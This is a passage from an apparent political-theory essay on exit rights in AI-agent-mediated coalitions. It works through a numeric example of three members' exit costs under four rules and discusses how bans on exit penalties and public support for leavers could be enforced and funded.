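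Under unanimous termination, Ines can refuse to renegotiate and keep her 70, while Paul stays on 30 even though he would make more alone. Under unilateral termination, Paul can threaten to end the agreement. Ines should then offer him better terms, because keeping 55 is better for her than the 50 she would make alone. In the model, the original split stays fixed for as long as the agreement lasts, and Heitzig names this as the first assumption about coalitions to relax.

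Another of Heitzig's results weakens the case for locking members in. If every agreement leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long run, and they share the long-run gain, the grand coalition forms under either rule, and four players reach it in at most three mergers. So, at least in the model, a coalition that keeps benefiting its members need not make leaving harder.

### Three members under four rules

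The exit-cost model can show how different exit rules would affect Ruth and two other members. Nadia is an electrician with her own savings and customers. Tomas drives a van he rents from the coalition. All three value their lives in the coalition at 100.

| Member | Outside option | Exit cost | Part of the exit cost that the coalition imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Tomas | 60 | 20 | 15 |
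| Ruth | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The coalition imposes exit costs by withholding leavers' work records, keeping their deposits, and removing them from other members' calendars. These measures don't affect Nadia, who never relied on the coalition for those things. The remaining 10 of Ruth's exit cost comes from moving house and finding new schools for her children.

Nadia would get 85 by leaving, so the coalition can add burdens worth 15 before she has a reason to go. Tomas would get 40, so it can add 60. Ruth would get minus 20, perhaps because she would have debts and nowhere to live, so it can add 120.

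| Rule | Nadia | Tomas | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal right of exit only | 15 | 60 | 120 |
| The coalition may impose no exit costs | 15 | 45 | 90 |
| Outside options are worth at least 60 | 15 | 60 | 80 |
| Both of these rules | 15 | 45 | 50 |

All three have the same formal right, yet Ruth would bear eight times as much as Nadia before leaving.

A ban on imposed costs helps Tomas by 15 and Ruth by 30, the amounts the coalition had added. The minimum outside option does nothing for Tomas, who already has 60, but helps Ruth by 40. With both rules, Ruth's limit falls from 120 to 50. That is still more than three times Nadia's, so Ruth would also need some protection inside the coalition.

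The limits matter more when a coalition can treat each member differently. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls AI agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which a seller sets each buyer's price using what it has learned about them. A coalition that reads Ruth's messages and pays her rent could estimate her limit quite accurately. It could then take 15 from Nadia, 60 from Tomas and 120 from Ruth, or 195 in all. If it had to take the same amount from everyone and wanted to keep all three, it could take only 15 from each.

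### Enforcing and paying for the rules

Anthropic says that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet, so even the formal right of exit would need new arrangements. A court can declare that Ruth has left, but it needs a way to make the software comply. The companies that supply agents could build in a command that ends all future commitments to a coalition, and a regulator could test it. This would cost little, but it would also have little effect on the coalition's stability, since the coalition could still keep Ruth while treating her very badly.

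To ban the penalties a group imposes on people who leave, someone has to distinguish them from the ordinary losses of leaving. This should be easier here than with shunning. If the coalition's software removes Ruth from 30 friends' calendars, none of those friends chose to avoid her, so the state can forbid the removal without telling anyone whom to see. An inspector can also look for the instruction in the code, whereas elders can pass on a threat without writing it down.

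The burden of this ban would fall mostly on the coalition, which would have to hand over records and return deposits. Some deposits serve a legitimate purpose. If the coalition leases 50 vans because 50 drivers have promised to use them, it needs protection against drivers who leave the next day. The rule should let it recover its actual loss, which might be two months' rent on a van until another driver takes it, and make it return the rest.

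Raising outside options costs much more. Lifting Ruth from 20 to 60 takes help worth 40, such as a flat, some income, and a public agent that can find her work. The state could pay for this through taxes or by charging the coalitions. If each of the 40,000 members paid 1, the fund could support 1,000 leavers in Ruth's position. It would be useful even if it supported fewer, because if the people who run the coalition believe that Ruth could claim the help, the most they can add to her burdens falls by 40, whether or not she ever claims it.

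The coalition might push its most expensive members onto the fund. If Ruth became seriously ill, it could pressure her to leave and let the public pay. The state could discourage this by charging a coalition more when an unusual number of its sick members left. Money also won't help Ruth much if the coalition holds the lease on every flat she could afford, so the state might have to reserve some housing for non-members.

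An unconditional basic income would work differently because members would receive it too. If it was worth 40 to Ruth wherever she lived, the value of her life inside would rise to 140 and that of her outside option to 60. The coalition could still add burdens worth 120 before she left, but she would then have 20 rather than the minus 20 she would have without the income. A basic income would protect her from the worst outcome without reducing how much the coalition could take from her.

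The rules affect stability most when members depend on one another. Suppose Nadia, Tomas and Ruth each represent a third of the members, the coalition asks every member to bear a burden of 40, and each third that leaves makes membership worth 10 less to the others. Nadia's third has a limit of 15, so it leaves under every rule, but what happens next depends on the rule.

- With only the formal right, everyone else stays.
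- If the coalition may impose no exit costs, Tomas's limit falls from 45 to 35 after Nadia's third goes, so his third leaves too. Ruth's third stays.
- If outside options are worth at least 60 but the coalition may still impose exit costs, Tomas's and Ruth's thirds both stay.
- With both rules, Tomas's third leaves, and Ruth's limit falls from 50 to 30. Her third then leaves, and the coalition ends.

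If the burden had been 10, nobody would have left under any of the rules. Easier exit would break up this coalition only because its burden is large. But a large burden is not always exploitation, since the 40 might pay for the care of members too ill to work. Nadia's third, with the best prospects elsewhere, would then be the first to stop contributing. The coalition could ask leavers for a few months' notice so it has time to adjust its insurance. If it needed Nadia's contributions permanently, a liberal state would do better to pay for the care through taxes than to let the coalition keep her from leaving.
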